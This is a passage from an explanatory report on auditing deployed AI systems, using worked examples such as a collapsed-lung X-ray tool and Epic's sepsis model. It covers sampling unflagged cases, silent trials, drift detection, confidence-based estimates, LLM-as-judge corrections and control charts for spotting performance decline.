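Readers would have to label all 7,000 images from those seven weeks to find every collapsed lung. If they checked only the 469 images that the tool flagged, they would confirm 126 and reject 343, which gives the correct precision of 27%. But they would miss the 14 cases among the 6,531 unflagged images, so the calculated sensitivity would be 100%, as it would be even for a tool that found half as many cases.

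Checking a random sample of the unflagged images removes this bias. Suppose readers check one in five, about 1,306 images, and find three collapsed lungs. Each represents five, so the system missed an estimated 15 in total, and its estimated sensitivity is 126 out of 141, or 89%. This estimate is rough, because finding three in the sample is compatible with about 3 to 44 misses overall, or a sensitivity between 74% and 98%.

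The hospital can do better by looking where misses are likely. It could check every unflagged image whose radiology report mentions a possible collapsed lung, and every one that scored just below the threshold, then take a random sample of the rest. This works as long as every image has a known chance of selection, so that the hospital can weight each miss correctly. ACR already offers hospitals continuous checks of their tools against radiology reports, which would help with the images whose reports mention a possible collapsed lung.

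Even this does not rule out further misses. If readers found no collapsed lungs in 500 of the remaining images, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 500, or about 39 misses across some 6,500 images. A hospital that considers that many misses implausible is assuming that its doctors read those images correctly the first time.

### How a change in patients can look like a change in the tool

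Suppose the hospital opens a walk-in clinic and begins to X-ray many people with minor complaints, so the share of images with a collapsed lung falls from 2% to 1%. In 1,000 images, the tool now flags 9 of the 10 positives and wrongly flags 49 or 50 of the 990 clear images. Precision falls from 27% to 15%, even though the tool's sensitivity and specificity have not changed. Doctors would notice more false alarms for each real case and might reasonably suspect a fault.

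A real fault could produce almost the same number. If the share of positives had stayed at 2% but the tool's sensitivity had halved to 45%, the tool would have flagged 9 of the 20 collapsed lungs and 49 clear images, for a precision of just under 16%. A hospital that checks only flagged images cannot distinguish a tool that misses 11 patients a week from one that misses a single patient. It could tell them apart by also checking a sample of the unflagged images.

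Overall sensitivity can also change when the mix of patients changes. Suppose the tool catches 91% of collapsed lungs on fixed machines and 80% on portable ones. If a tenth of positive cases come from portable machines, overall sensitivity is about 90%. If half do, it falls to 85.5%. Breaking the results down by machine type would show that sensitivity had not changed on either type, and that it had always been below the 85% limit on portable machines.

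The AUC depends on which patients the evaluators include, though not directly on how common the condition is. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern US. The AUC was 0.89 across all 198,494 patient encounters. More than two-thirds of these were emergency visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, of whom 10% had sepsis, the AUC was 0.75. Many of the patients who went home were probably easy to tell apart from those with sepsis, which would raise the overall AUC without making the model more useful to doctors on the wards.

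### Running the tool silently first

In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases but the people handling them do not see its output. A hospital can thus measure sensitivity and specificity on its own patients before any of them depend on the tool. The results are also easier to interpret, because the output cannot influence the doctors whose decisions may later serve as ground truth.

*The silent trial* describes a model that predicts obstructive hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney due to blocked urine flow, in infants. Its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than chance, when the researchers ran it silently on new patients. They found that the new data differed in the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format. After they corrected for this, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.91 on two separate sets of silent-trial data.

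Tests on stored data can miss practical faults as well. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* lists the checks that a silent run adds, such as whether inputs arrive reliably, how long results take and how many alerts staff would face. A collapsed-lung flag that appears 20 minutes after a doctor has read the image is useless, even if it is accurate.

Silent trials have no agreed method. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported statistics such as the AUC, but far fewer described the hardest part, checking the outputs against ground truth at the site. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions of Epic's model silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts. A new deployer should therefore plan a silent period before staff rely on the tool.

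### Measuring the doctor and the tool together

The hospital bought its tool to get patients seen sooner. A silent trial cannot test whether it does, because the trial leaves the queue unchanged. Once the tool is live, the hospital has to measure the combined performance of the doctors and the tool.

Suppose doctors working alone find 95 of every 100 collapsed lungs. The tool flags 90, and doctors confirm 89 of those. If they read the other 10 as carefully as before, they might find 8, for a total of 97. If they treat the lack of a flag as an all-clear and find only 3, the total is 92, which is fewer than they found without the tool. The tool's own sensitivity is 90% in both cases, so measuring it alone would not reveal the difference. Counting how often doctors agree with the tool isn't enough either. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that high agreement could mean doctors trust the tool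 sensibly or trust it too much.

An audit should compare the tool with what would happen without it. For waiting time, that means reading images in order of arrival. Suppose everyone used to wait an average of 60 minutes and flagged images now wait 15. If doctors read at the same speed as before, unflagged images must now wait about 63 minutes. The 18 patients with a collapsed lung whom the tool flagged each wait 45 minutes less, and the two it missed wait 3 minutes longer. The average wait for all 20 is about 20 minutes. The audit should compare that average with the claim, because the 15-minute figure leaves out the two patients the tool missed.

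A staged release gives a better comparison than waits before and after the launch, which could mislead because a winter surge or a new radiologist would also change them. A group of four hospitals might switch the tool on at one site each month, in random order, and compare sites with and without it during the same weeks. The group can also stop after the first site if results fall below the acceptance limits. Poursoltan and colleagues prefer randomisation where it is feasible and include staggered introduction among the alternatives.

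After deployment, effective treatment can also make a tool appear less accurate. If a sepsis alert leads to early antibiotics and the patient never develops organ damage, the records may show no sepsis and the alert will count as false. The X-ray tool largely avoids this problem because treatment cannot change whether the lung had already collapsed when the image was taken.

Each new version needs its own staged release. The Hyperscribe team scores each one on its 823 stored cases before clinicians use it. The computing costs about $3,600 per version, much less than the clinicians' time cost, and the team does not have to spend that time again.

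### The Epic Sepsis Model from 2021 to 2026

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* was the first large outside test of Epic's sepsis model. It used the records of 27,697 adults admitted to the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. That threshold was within Epic's recommended range, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. At that threshold the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and its AUC of 0.63 was well below Epic's own figures.

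The researchers also compared the model with what clinicians were already doing. One in eight alerts was correct, but only 183, or one in 38, concerned patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

A later Michigan study suggested that even some correct alerts had given doctors little new information. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model did no better than chance when the researchers used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment. Dutta and colleagues report an AUC of 0.62 overall and 0.47 before treatment. The model's first version used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection.

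Three large evaluations of Epic's second version appeared in 2026. All of them used Sepsis-3, the clinical definition on which Epic trained it:

| | Wong and colleagues | Dutta and colleagues | Tuttle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 227,091 | 198,494 | 31,951 |
| Tuned to local records | Yes | Yes | No |
| Silent | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUC per hospital stay | 0.82–0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
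| AUC per prediction | 0.75–0.86 (next 4 hours) | 0.84 (next 8 hours) | 0.62 (next 8 hours) |
| Precision per stay, at about 60% sensitivity | 13–26% | 20% | 14.5% |

The second version ranks patients well per hospital stay, and the precision Epic reports, 14% to 20%, is close to what outsiders found. The disagreement is over individual predictions. Two things inflate the model's measured performance in the per-stay analysis by Tuttle and colleagues. The analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, which ignores any false alarms the same patient had set off days earlier. Also, patients without sepsis typically left within hours, so they had little time to trigger a false alarm.

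When the researchers assessed the predictions hour by hour, precision fell to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each correct one. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to spare their staff, but muting them for eight hours lowered the AUC to 0.53, because an early false alarm could silence a later correct one. The other two studies found much better results per prediction. Local tuning may explain part of the gap, but Tuttle's team also averaged its results differently, so it is unclear how much tuning helped.

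Measured performance still depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.94 with the definition used for US hospital quality reporting and 0.85 with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition. The quality-reporting definition produced the highest AUC of the three definitions but lower precision than Sepsis-3, partly because it counted fewer than half as many patients as having sepsis.

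The second version also seems to rely less on doctors' suspicions. Wong and colleagues found an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis). Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance was not significantly worse before clinicians recognised sepsis. Their results for cultures and antibiotics fit that conclusion, but the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 for predictions made before the first lactate order.

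None of the three studies tested whether the second version saves lives. Dutta's team found only one study suggesting that alerts from Epic's model might save lives. In that 2023 comparison, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after the alerts began. However, the study used billing codes to identify sepsis, and staff who had become more aware of sepsis may have diagnosed more mild cases. That would lower the death rate among diagnosed patients even if the alerts prevented no deaths.

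## What can be measured when the right answers are late or missing?

Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* that correct answers often arrive only after a model's errors have caused damage. Suppose a bank uses a model to make 1,000 five-year loans a month, and checks the model's predictions against whether borrowers default within the first year. By the time it can check the first month's predictions, it has made another 12,000 loans with the same model.

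Some right answers never become available. The bank will not find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and an employer will not find out how a rejected candidate would have done the job. Other answers can be obtained but take a lot of work. The Hyperscribe scores, for example, required 919 hours of clinicians' time.

Even a short wait for correct answers can delay an alarm. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a classifier that handles 300 cases a day while conditions gradually worsen. The monitor raised an alarm soon after performance began to fall when correct answers arrived immediately, but the alarm lagged by several steps of about 1.7 days each when they arrived a week late.

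Sometimes an earlier outcome can stand in for a late one. Dolin and colleagues give the example of using hospital readmission within 30 days in place of readmission within 90. The bank could similarly count missed payments in the first three months. This works only while the early outcome predicts the late one. If the bank lets new borrowers skip their first few payments, early missed payments will fall even if just as many people eventually default.

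When no early outcome is usable, a provider can examine the system's inputs, its reported confidence, another model's assessment of its outputs, or reports from users. Vadlamani and colleagues suggest that auditors who cannot directly check whether a system is breaking its limits should estimate the risk that it is. Most experiments on these methods use stored data or simulated changes, so it is unclear how well the methods work in live systems.

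### Tests for changed inputs

The cheapest check is whether the system's inputs still resemble those in its validation data. A common measure for a single number, such as a patient's age, is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

D = the largest value, over all x, of |F₀(x) − F₁(x)|

Here F₀(x) is the share of the old data at or below x, and F₁(x) is the same share in the new data. Suppose 40% of the patients in the collapsed-lung tool's validation data were aged 50 or under, and this month 55% are. If the gap is no larger at any other age, the distance is 0.15. With 1,000 patients in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a distance above about 0.06, so the hospital's patients have become younger.

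The tool may still work just as well. If it finds the same share of collapsed lungs in younger and older patients, its sensitivity has not changed. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, notes that such tests need no correct answers but can detect shifts that do not affect overall performance.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance handles one number at a time, so it does not directly apply to a whole X-ray. For complex data, Dolin and colleagues describe other distances and a general way to turn any of them into a test. The hospital pools the old and new images, splits them randomly into two groups perhaps 1,000 times, and counts how often the random groups differ at least as much as the old and new images do.

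The more serious problem is that harm can occur without any change in the inputs. Suppose a large local employer plans layoffs. This month's loan applicants have the same incomes, debts and ages as last month's, so every distance between the two groups is close to zero, but more of this month's applicants will default. Statisticians call a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers "concept drift", and no test that uses only inputs can detect it.

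*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) demonstrated this with lending data. It ran two simulations that altered borrowers' incomes, debts and use of credit, one of which also reversed between 2% and 20% of the default labels. Every measure that didn't require correct answers gave identical results in both simulations, in all ten periods. This was inevitable because none of those measures uses the labels, but it shows that such a monitor can completely miss a change in them. The monitor also rated the data "critical" before anything was altered, so its overall rating could not distinguish the altered data from the original.

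In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, a classifier's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. A distance measure applied to each of 22 inputs raised occasional alerts, but it also raised them before the change, and they did not become more common as the change grew. Another monitor, which checked whether the inputs still followed their old patterns, never raised an alert.

A more selective approach looks only for input changes that are likely to cause errors. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a method called D3M, which compares the original model with others that perform about as well on the training data. If some of these strongly disagree with the original on new inputs, the training data does little to show which model is right, and the original may well be wrong. The researchers found that D3M detected harmful changes effectively. However,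 their theory assumes that the same input still has the same correct answer, so it does not cover the layoffs in the loan example.

Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to replace occasional manual checks with statistical tests that have known error rates. Hospitals would first test for a change in the data, including concept drift. If they found one, they would test whether performance had suffered and then look for the patients most affected. The performance test can check whether the system has declined too much since release or whether it has fallen below a fixed minimum, and the results may differ. If the collapsed-lung tool's sensitivity drops from 92% to 87% and the hospital tolerates a decline of three points, the tool has declined too much but still meets its 85% acceptance limit.

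Dolin and colleagues also propose testing whether errors have shifted to a particular kind of patient, which could happen while the average stays the same. The performance tests and the test for concept drift all need correct answers. A hospital that tested only the inputs to save money would therefore never reach the performance test if concept drift were the only change. They call the shortage of correct answers an open problem and suggest, among other things, having experts label the cases where the model is least certain. They argue for this approach but report no experiments, and they do not cover generative models.

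### The system's own confidence

Many classifiers give each output a confidence, which is the estimated probability that the output is correct. If these confidences are calibrated, about 90% of the outputs with a confidence of 0.90 are correct, and the average confidence is an estimate of accuracy. For example, if four outputs have confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60, the expected number of correct answers is their sum, 3.15, which implies an accuracy of about 79%.

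The same probabilities can estimate other measures. Suppose the outputs at 0.95 and 0.70 flag a collapsed lung, and those at 0.90 and 0.60 do not. The expected number of correct flags is 0.95 + 0.70 = 1.65 out of 2, for a precision of about 83%. The expected number of missed cases is 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50, so the estimated sensitivity is 1.65 out of 2.15, or 77%. Four images are too few for a reliable estimate, but the same calculation works on thousands.

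Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring (Abstract Reprint)*, report a proof that a model's average confidence is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy under certain assumptions. They also compared this average with more complex estimators on synthetic data whose inputs had shifted. The average outperformed them in many cases, but the ranking depended heavily on the case, so a provider cannot choose an estimator from published results alone.

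Calibration is hard when one answer is rare. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) reports that neural networks tend to be overconfident about common answers and underconfident about rare ones. A single correction for all outputs can fix the estimate of overall accuracy but worsen the estimate for the rare answer. For the collapsed-lung tool, where 98% of images are negative, the hospital could get a good estimate of accuracy but a poor one of sensitivity, which matters more.

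Li and colleagues therefore adjust the confidence for each answer separately, using labelled data from before deployment. They tested their tool, MOVAL, on six tasks and 6,572 test settings, including medical images from different sources. Its estimation error was 43% lower than earlier methods' on real-world classification tasks, and more than 50% lower on tasks of outlining objects in an image. The test images came from stored sets with known answers, so a provider would still need to check the estimates on its own cases.

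Better calibration before release does not help if the relation between inputs and correct answers later changes. In the loan example, the layoff plans do not appear in the applicants' data, so the model assigns the same confidences as before. The estimated accuracy stays at 79% even if the true accuracy has fallen to 60%. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that the old calibration is no longer valid, but the model may still assign high confidence to predictions that are now wrong.

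*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) shows how large the gap between estimated and actual error can become. It tests one model trained on Telegram data from a single January and another trained on Reddit data from 2019, both applied unchanged to later data. The monitor estimates error as the average of one minus the model's confidence, which would equal the error rate if the model were calibrated.

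| Data | Period | Monitor | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | January | 21.2% | 13.4% |
| Telegram | March | 24.7% | 27.5% |
| Telegram | May | 24.2% | 34.6% |
| Reddit | 2019 | 24.1% | 15.3% |
| Reddit | 2021 | 26.3% | 31.8% |
| Reddit | 2023 | 26.8% | 34.5% |

On Telegram, the monitor's error estimate fell slightly between March and May while the true error rose by seven points. On Reddit, the estimate rose by less than three points in four years while the true error more than doubled. Someone watching the Reddit monitor might have noticed a slow decline in performance without realising how serious it was. The monitor used raw confidence, so calibration could have corrected the starting estimates, but it probably would not have revealed most of the later increase in error.

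Providers can combine a model's confidence scores with occasional labelling. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes a method that updates its estimate of performance as the data changes and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. When the uncertainty passes a threshold, the method selects the cases that contribute most to it for labelling. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, this kind of monitoring is reliable for gradual changes but not abrupt ones. Because a sudden change might not raise the measured uncertainty, a provider should also label a small random sample on a fixed schedule.

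### A language model as judge

For written outputs, a provider can have a language model mark each answer right or wrong. Suppose a hospital uses a chatbot to summarise 10,000 radiology reports a month. A judge model compares each summary with its report and marks 12% of the summaries wrong. The hospital has doctors check a sample and finds that the judge catches 80% of real errors and passes 95% of good summaries.

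The true error rate, e, then follows from the judge's own mistakes:

e = (m + s − 1) / (c + s − 1) = (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75 ≈ 9.3%

Here m is the share of answers the judge marks wrong, c is the share of real errors it catches, and s is the share of good answers it passes. About 933 summaries contain real errors. The judge catches 747 of them and also marks 453 good summaries wrong, so more than a third of the 1,200 summaries it marks wrong are good.

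Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models used as judges and add a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the judge's marks and the human sample. They tested it on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The raw judge scores were biased for all six chatbots, and the correction reduced the bias for each. The 95% intervals contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials.

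Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the judge's error rate on all the cases and corrects it by the average difference between the human and judge labels on the human-checked sample. Suppose the judge marks 12% of 10,000 summaries as wrong. Doctors check a random 500 of them and find errors in 47 (9.4%), while the judge marks 61 of the same 500 as wrong (12.2%). The judge's rate is 2.8 points too high on the sample, so the estimate for all 10,000 summaries is 12% − 2.8% = 9.2%.

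The hospital could also ignore the judge and use the doctors' figure of 9.4%, which has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. Prediction-powered inference reduces the margin to about 2.3 points, but the Rogan–Gladen correction increases it to 2.9, because the hospital has to estimate c from only 47 errors. Lee and colleagues likewise found that none of the seven judges they examined on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, a judge was accurate enough.

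The Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful when the hospital wants to reuse its human sample. Suppose the judge marks 20% of next month's summaries wrong, and still catches 80% of errors and passes 95% of good summaries. The formula correctly gives a true error rate of 20%, because the judge's misses and false alarms cancel out. Subtracting last month's correction of 2.8 points would give 17.2%, which is too low. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference generally becomes biased in this way when the true error rate differs between the human sample and the cases under test.

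Reusing the sample of human labels is risky if the system changes, because a judge may be better at marking one model's answers than another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used two LLM judges to compare two small language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judges' raw marks put it about 12 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of human labels widened the error. Gemma then appeared 22 to 33 points behind, and the confidence intervals excluded a tie.

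The denominator of the formula, c + s − 1, explains much of this. It is 0.75 in the hospital example. For the judges' marks, it was 0.38 to 0.53 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 to 0.18 on Gemma's. Dividing by 0.1 turns an error of one point into an error of ten. PPI++, a refined version of prediction-powered inference, relies less on the judge when the judge is poor. With separate human labels for each model, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points, about three times the true gap.

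Fiedler recommends that evaluators report the judge's accuracy separately for each model, with confidence intervals, and make weaker claims when that accuracy is low or differs between models. For the hospital, this means having doctors check a new sample whenever the chatbot's provider releases a new version, even if the judge stays the same.

### Complaints, overrides and incident reports

Users sometimes notice failures that no test covers. A patient may complain that a summary left out an allergy, which a judge that only compares findings would miss. But the number of complaints depends on how many failures people notice and report, not just how many occur. If two hospitals each have 100 bad summaries, and staff report half of them at one and 5% at the other, the first receives 50 complaints and the second five.

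Rao and colleagues record several reasons for such differences. A participant in NIST's workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Other users may find reporting too much trouble or not know they can do it. If complaints fall after a hospital lengthens its reporting form, the fall is therefore not evidence that the AI system has improved.

Overrides are easier to log but depend on the staff's judgement as well as the system's accuracy. The collapsed-lung tool produces 67 flags a week, 49 of them false. If doctors dismiss exactly those 49, the override rate is 73%. If they grow tired of false alarms and dismiss 60, the rate rises to 90%, although the tool has not changed and at least 11 of the dismissed flags were correct. Overrides also leave out the two collapsed lungs the tool misses each week, because there is no flag to dismiss.

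Public incident reports are even more selective. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage and that companies have little incentive to report. Incident databases also use different criteria, so their totals are hard to compare.

A provider can use all these reports to decide what to investigate. If three doctors complain about summaries of children's scans, the hospital can have experts check a random sample of such summaries to estimate their error rate. To measure users' opinions, the hospital should invite randomly chosen users to respond and follow up with those who do not.

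### When an alert changes the outcome

Early antibiotics can make a correct sepsis alert look false, and extra care can likewise prevent a readmission that a model correctly predicted. Dolin and colleagues list this as a cause of concept drift, because the model then treats the patient as having been at low risk.

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 discharged patients as likely to return to hospital within a month. Without help, 40 of them would return, but visits from a nurse prevent half of those readmissions. Of the 900 patients the model did not flag, 45 return. Calculated from the hospital's records, the model's precision is 20% and its sensitivity is 31% (20 of 65). Without the visits, the figures would have been 40% and 47% (40 of 85). If the provider retrains the model on these records, the new version may stop flagging the patients who benefit most from the visits.

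Acting on a model's predictions can also make the model appear more accurate than it was. If doctors stop treating patients who the model predicts will die, some will die because of the prediction.

One remedy is to judge the prediction by something the response to it cannot change. A blood test taken at the moment of a sepsis alert, before any treatment, can show whether the patient was already ill. This does not work for readmission, which has not yet happened when the nurse visits. A silent trial also avoids the problem, but only until staff start using the system.

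The most reliable remedy is to withhold the response from a few randomly chosen cases. If the hospital flags 1,000 patients over a year and 100 of them receive no visits, about 40 of those 100 should return, compared with 180 of the other 900. The comparison shows both the model's true precision and the benefit of the visits, but about 20 people go back to hospital who might not have needed to. Withholding treatment would be indefensible for sepsis or a collapsed lung. It is easier to justify when there are too few nurses to visit everyone, because a lottery provides the comparison without reducing the number of visits. A bank can do something similar by lending to a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject and accepting the extra defaults.

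When random selection is impossible, the hospital can compare patients just above and just below the alert threshold. If the threshold is a score of 60, patients who score 59 and 61 have almost the same risk, but only those at 61 receive visits. The outcomes of patients at 59 therefore show roughly what would have happened to those at 61 without visits. This comparison gives little information about patients with much higher scores, such as 95.

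The hospital can also search its records for flagged patients who were not visited, and give more weight to those who most resemble the patients who were. This assumes that the records contain every important reason why some patients were visited and others were not. If nurses skipped patients who sounded well on the phone and nobody wrote that down, the unvisited patients would be healthier than their records indicate, and the hospital would underestimate both the model's precision and the benefit of the visits.

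## How can a provider tell a real change from chance, and what should follow?

Suppose the X-ray tool misses 10% of collapsed lungs, as its provider claims. In a typical week it misses two of the 20, but chance alone will produce some weeks with no misses and others with five. A hospital could run an ordinary significance test every Monday and investigate whenever a tool with a 10% miss rate would have less than a 5% chance of missing that many or more. With 20 positives, that means investigating after five or more misses, which happens by chance in 4.3% of weeks. Over a year, the hospital would have a 90% chance of at least one false alarm.

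A hospital that pools all its results since launch and retests them every week will still eventually get a "significant" result, even if nothing has changed. The test's 5% error rate holds only if the hospital runs it once, at a sample size chosen in advance.

### Control charts

Walter Shewhart devised the control chart in the 1920s to help factories with this problem. The chart plots a measure over time against a limit, usually three standard deviations from the expected value. The X-ray tool is expected to miss two collapsed lungs a week, with a standard deviation of about 1.3, so the hospital would investigate at seven or more misses. False alarms would occur about once every eight years. But if the miss rate doubled to 20%, the hospital would take 11.5 weeks on average to notice. The hospital compares each week's count with the limit separately, so even three weeks in a row with six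 misses would not trigger an alarm.

A cumulative-sum chart, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, carries evidence over from one case to the next. The hospital first picks two miss rates to distinguish, here 10% and 20%. A miss is twice as likely at the higher rate, so it adds ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.69 to the sum. A catch is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so it adds ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.12. The sum after case t is:

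Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + score of case t)

Starting from zero, one miss raises the sum to 0.69, five catches bring it down to 0.10, and two more misses raise it to 1.49. The sum never falls below zero, because a negative sum built up over a long run of catches could hide a later decline. At a miss rate of 10%, ten cases lower the sum by 0.37 on average, so it keeps returning to zero. At 20%, ten cases raise it by 0.44 on average, and it climbs until it reaches a preset threshold and triggers an alarm.

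These are the approximate results for the X-ray tool:

| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after the miss rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 5 misses in a week | 23 weeks | 2.7 weeks |
| 7 misses in a week | 8 years | 11.5 weeks |
| Sum reaches 3 | 31 weeks | 2.6 weeks |
| Sum reaches 4 | 94 weeks | 3.7 weeks |
| Sum reaches 5.5 | 8.5 years | 5.4 weeks |

At a height of 5.5, false alarms are about as rare as with the seven-miss rule, but the hospital detects the change more than twice as fast. At a height of 3, it would detect the change almost three weeks sooner still. During those weeks the tool would miss about 11 patients, roughly twice as many as it should. Whether the earlier detection justifies a false alarm every seven months depends on what the hospital does after an alarm. A low height makes sense if the hospital only re-reads some images, but if it switches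 the tool off, it should probably wait for stronger evidence.

The chart is less sensitive to changes smaller than the one it was designed to detect. If the miss rate rose to 15%, the acceptance limit, the scores for catches and misses would nearly cancel out, and an alarm at a height of 4 would take around ten weeks. The chart also assumes that the hospital finds every miss. If readers check only one in five unflagged images, most misses never enter the sum, so the hospital has to recalculate the scores and accept a longer delay before an alarm.

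### Sequential tests and confidence sequences

A cumulative-sum chart runs indefinitely, but sometimes a hospital needs to settle a question once, such as whether a new version misses 10% or 20% of collapsed lungs. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, uses the same scores without the floor at zero. The hospital stops when the sum reaches 2.94, which favours 20%, or −2.94, which favours 10%. These boundaries come from ln(0.95/0.05) and give about a 5% chance of error in each direction. The test needs 65 to 75 positives on average, compared with about 133 for a fixed-sample test with the same error rates.

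A confidence sequence gives the hospital a new interval after every case, with a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value. An ordinary 95% interval has that guarantee for only one look at the data. With a confidence sequence, an auditor can arrive at any time and read off a valid result without asking how often the provider has already looked.

Confidence sequences give wider intervals, though. After 139 positives and a measured sensitivity of 90%, the ordinary margin of error is 5 points, while a common type of confidence sequence has a margin of about 7.7 points. Narrowing that margin to 5 points takes about 340 positives, or 17 weeks instead of seven.

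A confidence sequence can also be slow to reveal a recent decline because it usually tracks the average since launch. If the tool catches 90% of the first 1,000 collapsed lungs and then 80% for the next four weeks, its average falls only to 89.3%. The hospital could use a confidence sequence to check whether a version meets its acceptance limit and a cumulative-sum chart to watch for later changes.

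### Correcting for many subgroups

The claims table applies the sensitivity limit to six subgroups: women and men, patients under and over 65, and portable and fixed machines. If the hospital runs a chart with a height of 4 for each subgroup, it gets a false alarm on one of the six charts about every 31 weeks. Raising the height to about 5.1 restores the original interval of 94 weeks.

This correction delays detection most in small groups. Portable machines supply only two positives a week, so the hospital would need about 37 weeks to notice that misses had doubled if it set the height at 4, and about 50 weeks if it set it at 5.1. It could reasonably keep the lower height for portable machines and accept more false alarms, especially if it already suspects that the tool does worse on those machines.

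Some providers may want to search hundreds of subgroups for problems. If 200 groups have no real problem and the provider tests each at the 5% level, about ten will look bad by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags, so it is useful for drawing up a shortlist. The provider should then check the shortlisted groups on new cases. An auditor needs to know how many groups the provider searched, because one bad result out of 200 is much weaker evidence than a bad result in a group the provider named beforehand.

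### Auditing as monitoring constraint violations

Vadlamani and colleagues want to build auditing around this kind of statistics, and they define it as "monitoring constraint violations under uncertainty". A constraint is a property the system must maintain, such as a sensitivity of at least 85% on portable machines. The auditor continually estimates the risk that the system is violating each constraint, and someone intervenes when that risk passes an acceptable threshold. Developers use the results to improve the next version, which then goes through the same checks.

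I think the framing is right, but it includes no rule for when to raise an alarm and no way to choose the acceptable risk. The hospital still has to make most of the hard decisions, including how to weigh false alarms against missed patients. Vadlamani and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. Many safety properties have no measurable definition, correct answers may be missing, and when people and AI work together, it is hard to separate the system's behaviour from theirs.

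Conformal fairness, the example they develop furthest, requires the test cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning roughly that the two sets don't differ systematically. A new kind of patient among the test cases would break that assumption.

Their definition of success also needs a safeguard against passing by chance. They would count an audit as successful if developers use its results to produce a model that passes. But if ten successive versions all breach the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing anyway, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes. The pass rule should therefore become stricter with each attempt, and the provider should disclose the failed attempts.

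### From an alarm to its cause

Participants in NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that organisations need "deviation thresholds" to trigger reviews or corrective action. One participant found it unclear what the plan was after someone detected an anomaly. The hospital can write that plan when it sets the alarm threshold, including details of who can switch the tool off and how quickly they must decide.

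The radiologists on duty should hear about an alarm the same day so they can take more care with unflagged images. The provider should hear soon afterwards, because other hospitals may use the same version and need a warning. Some failures also start legal reporting deadlines.

Before investigating the tool, the hospital should check the evidence behind the alarm. A new radiologist who reports collapsed lungs too readily would make the tool appear to miss more of them. If the misses are real, there are four main places to look:

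| Possible source | Example for the X-ray tool | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | New portable machines produce noisier images | Compare miss rates by machine |
| Model | An update changed the alert threshold | Run both versions on the same stored images |
| Infrastructure | A server compresses images before the tool receives them | Compare the original files with what the tool received |
| Users | Staff send side views, which the provider excluded | Review the inputs for the missed cases |

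These checks depend on records from before the alarm. *AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Ekaputra and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that extracts information from environmental permits. Its logs included version numbers, timestamps, whether each run had finished, the system's confidence and users' corrections. Operators could use these to track the average confidence for each type of information and look for patterns in the errors. The paper advises against recording everything, partly for privacy, and suggests starting from the questions an auditor would need to answer.

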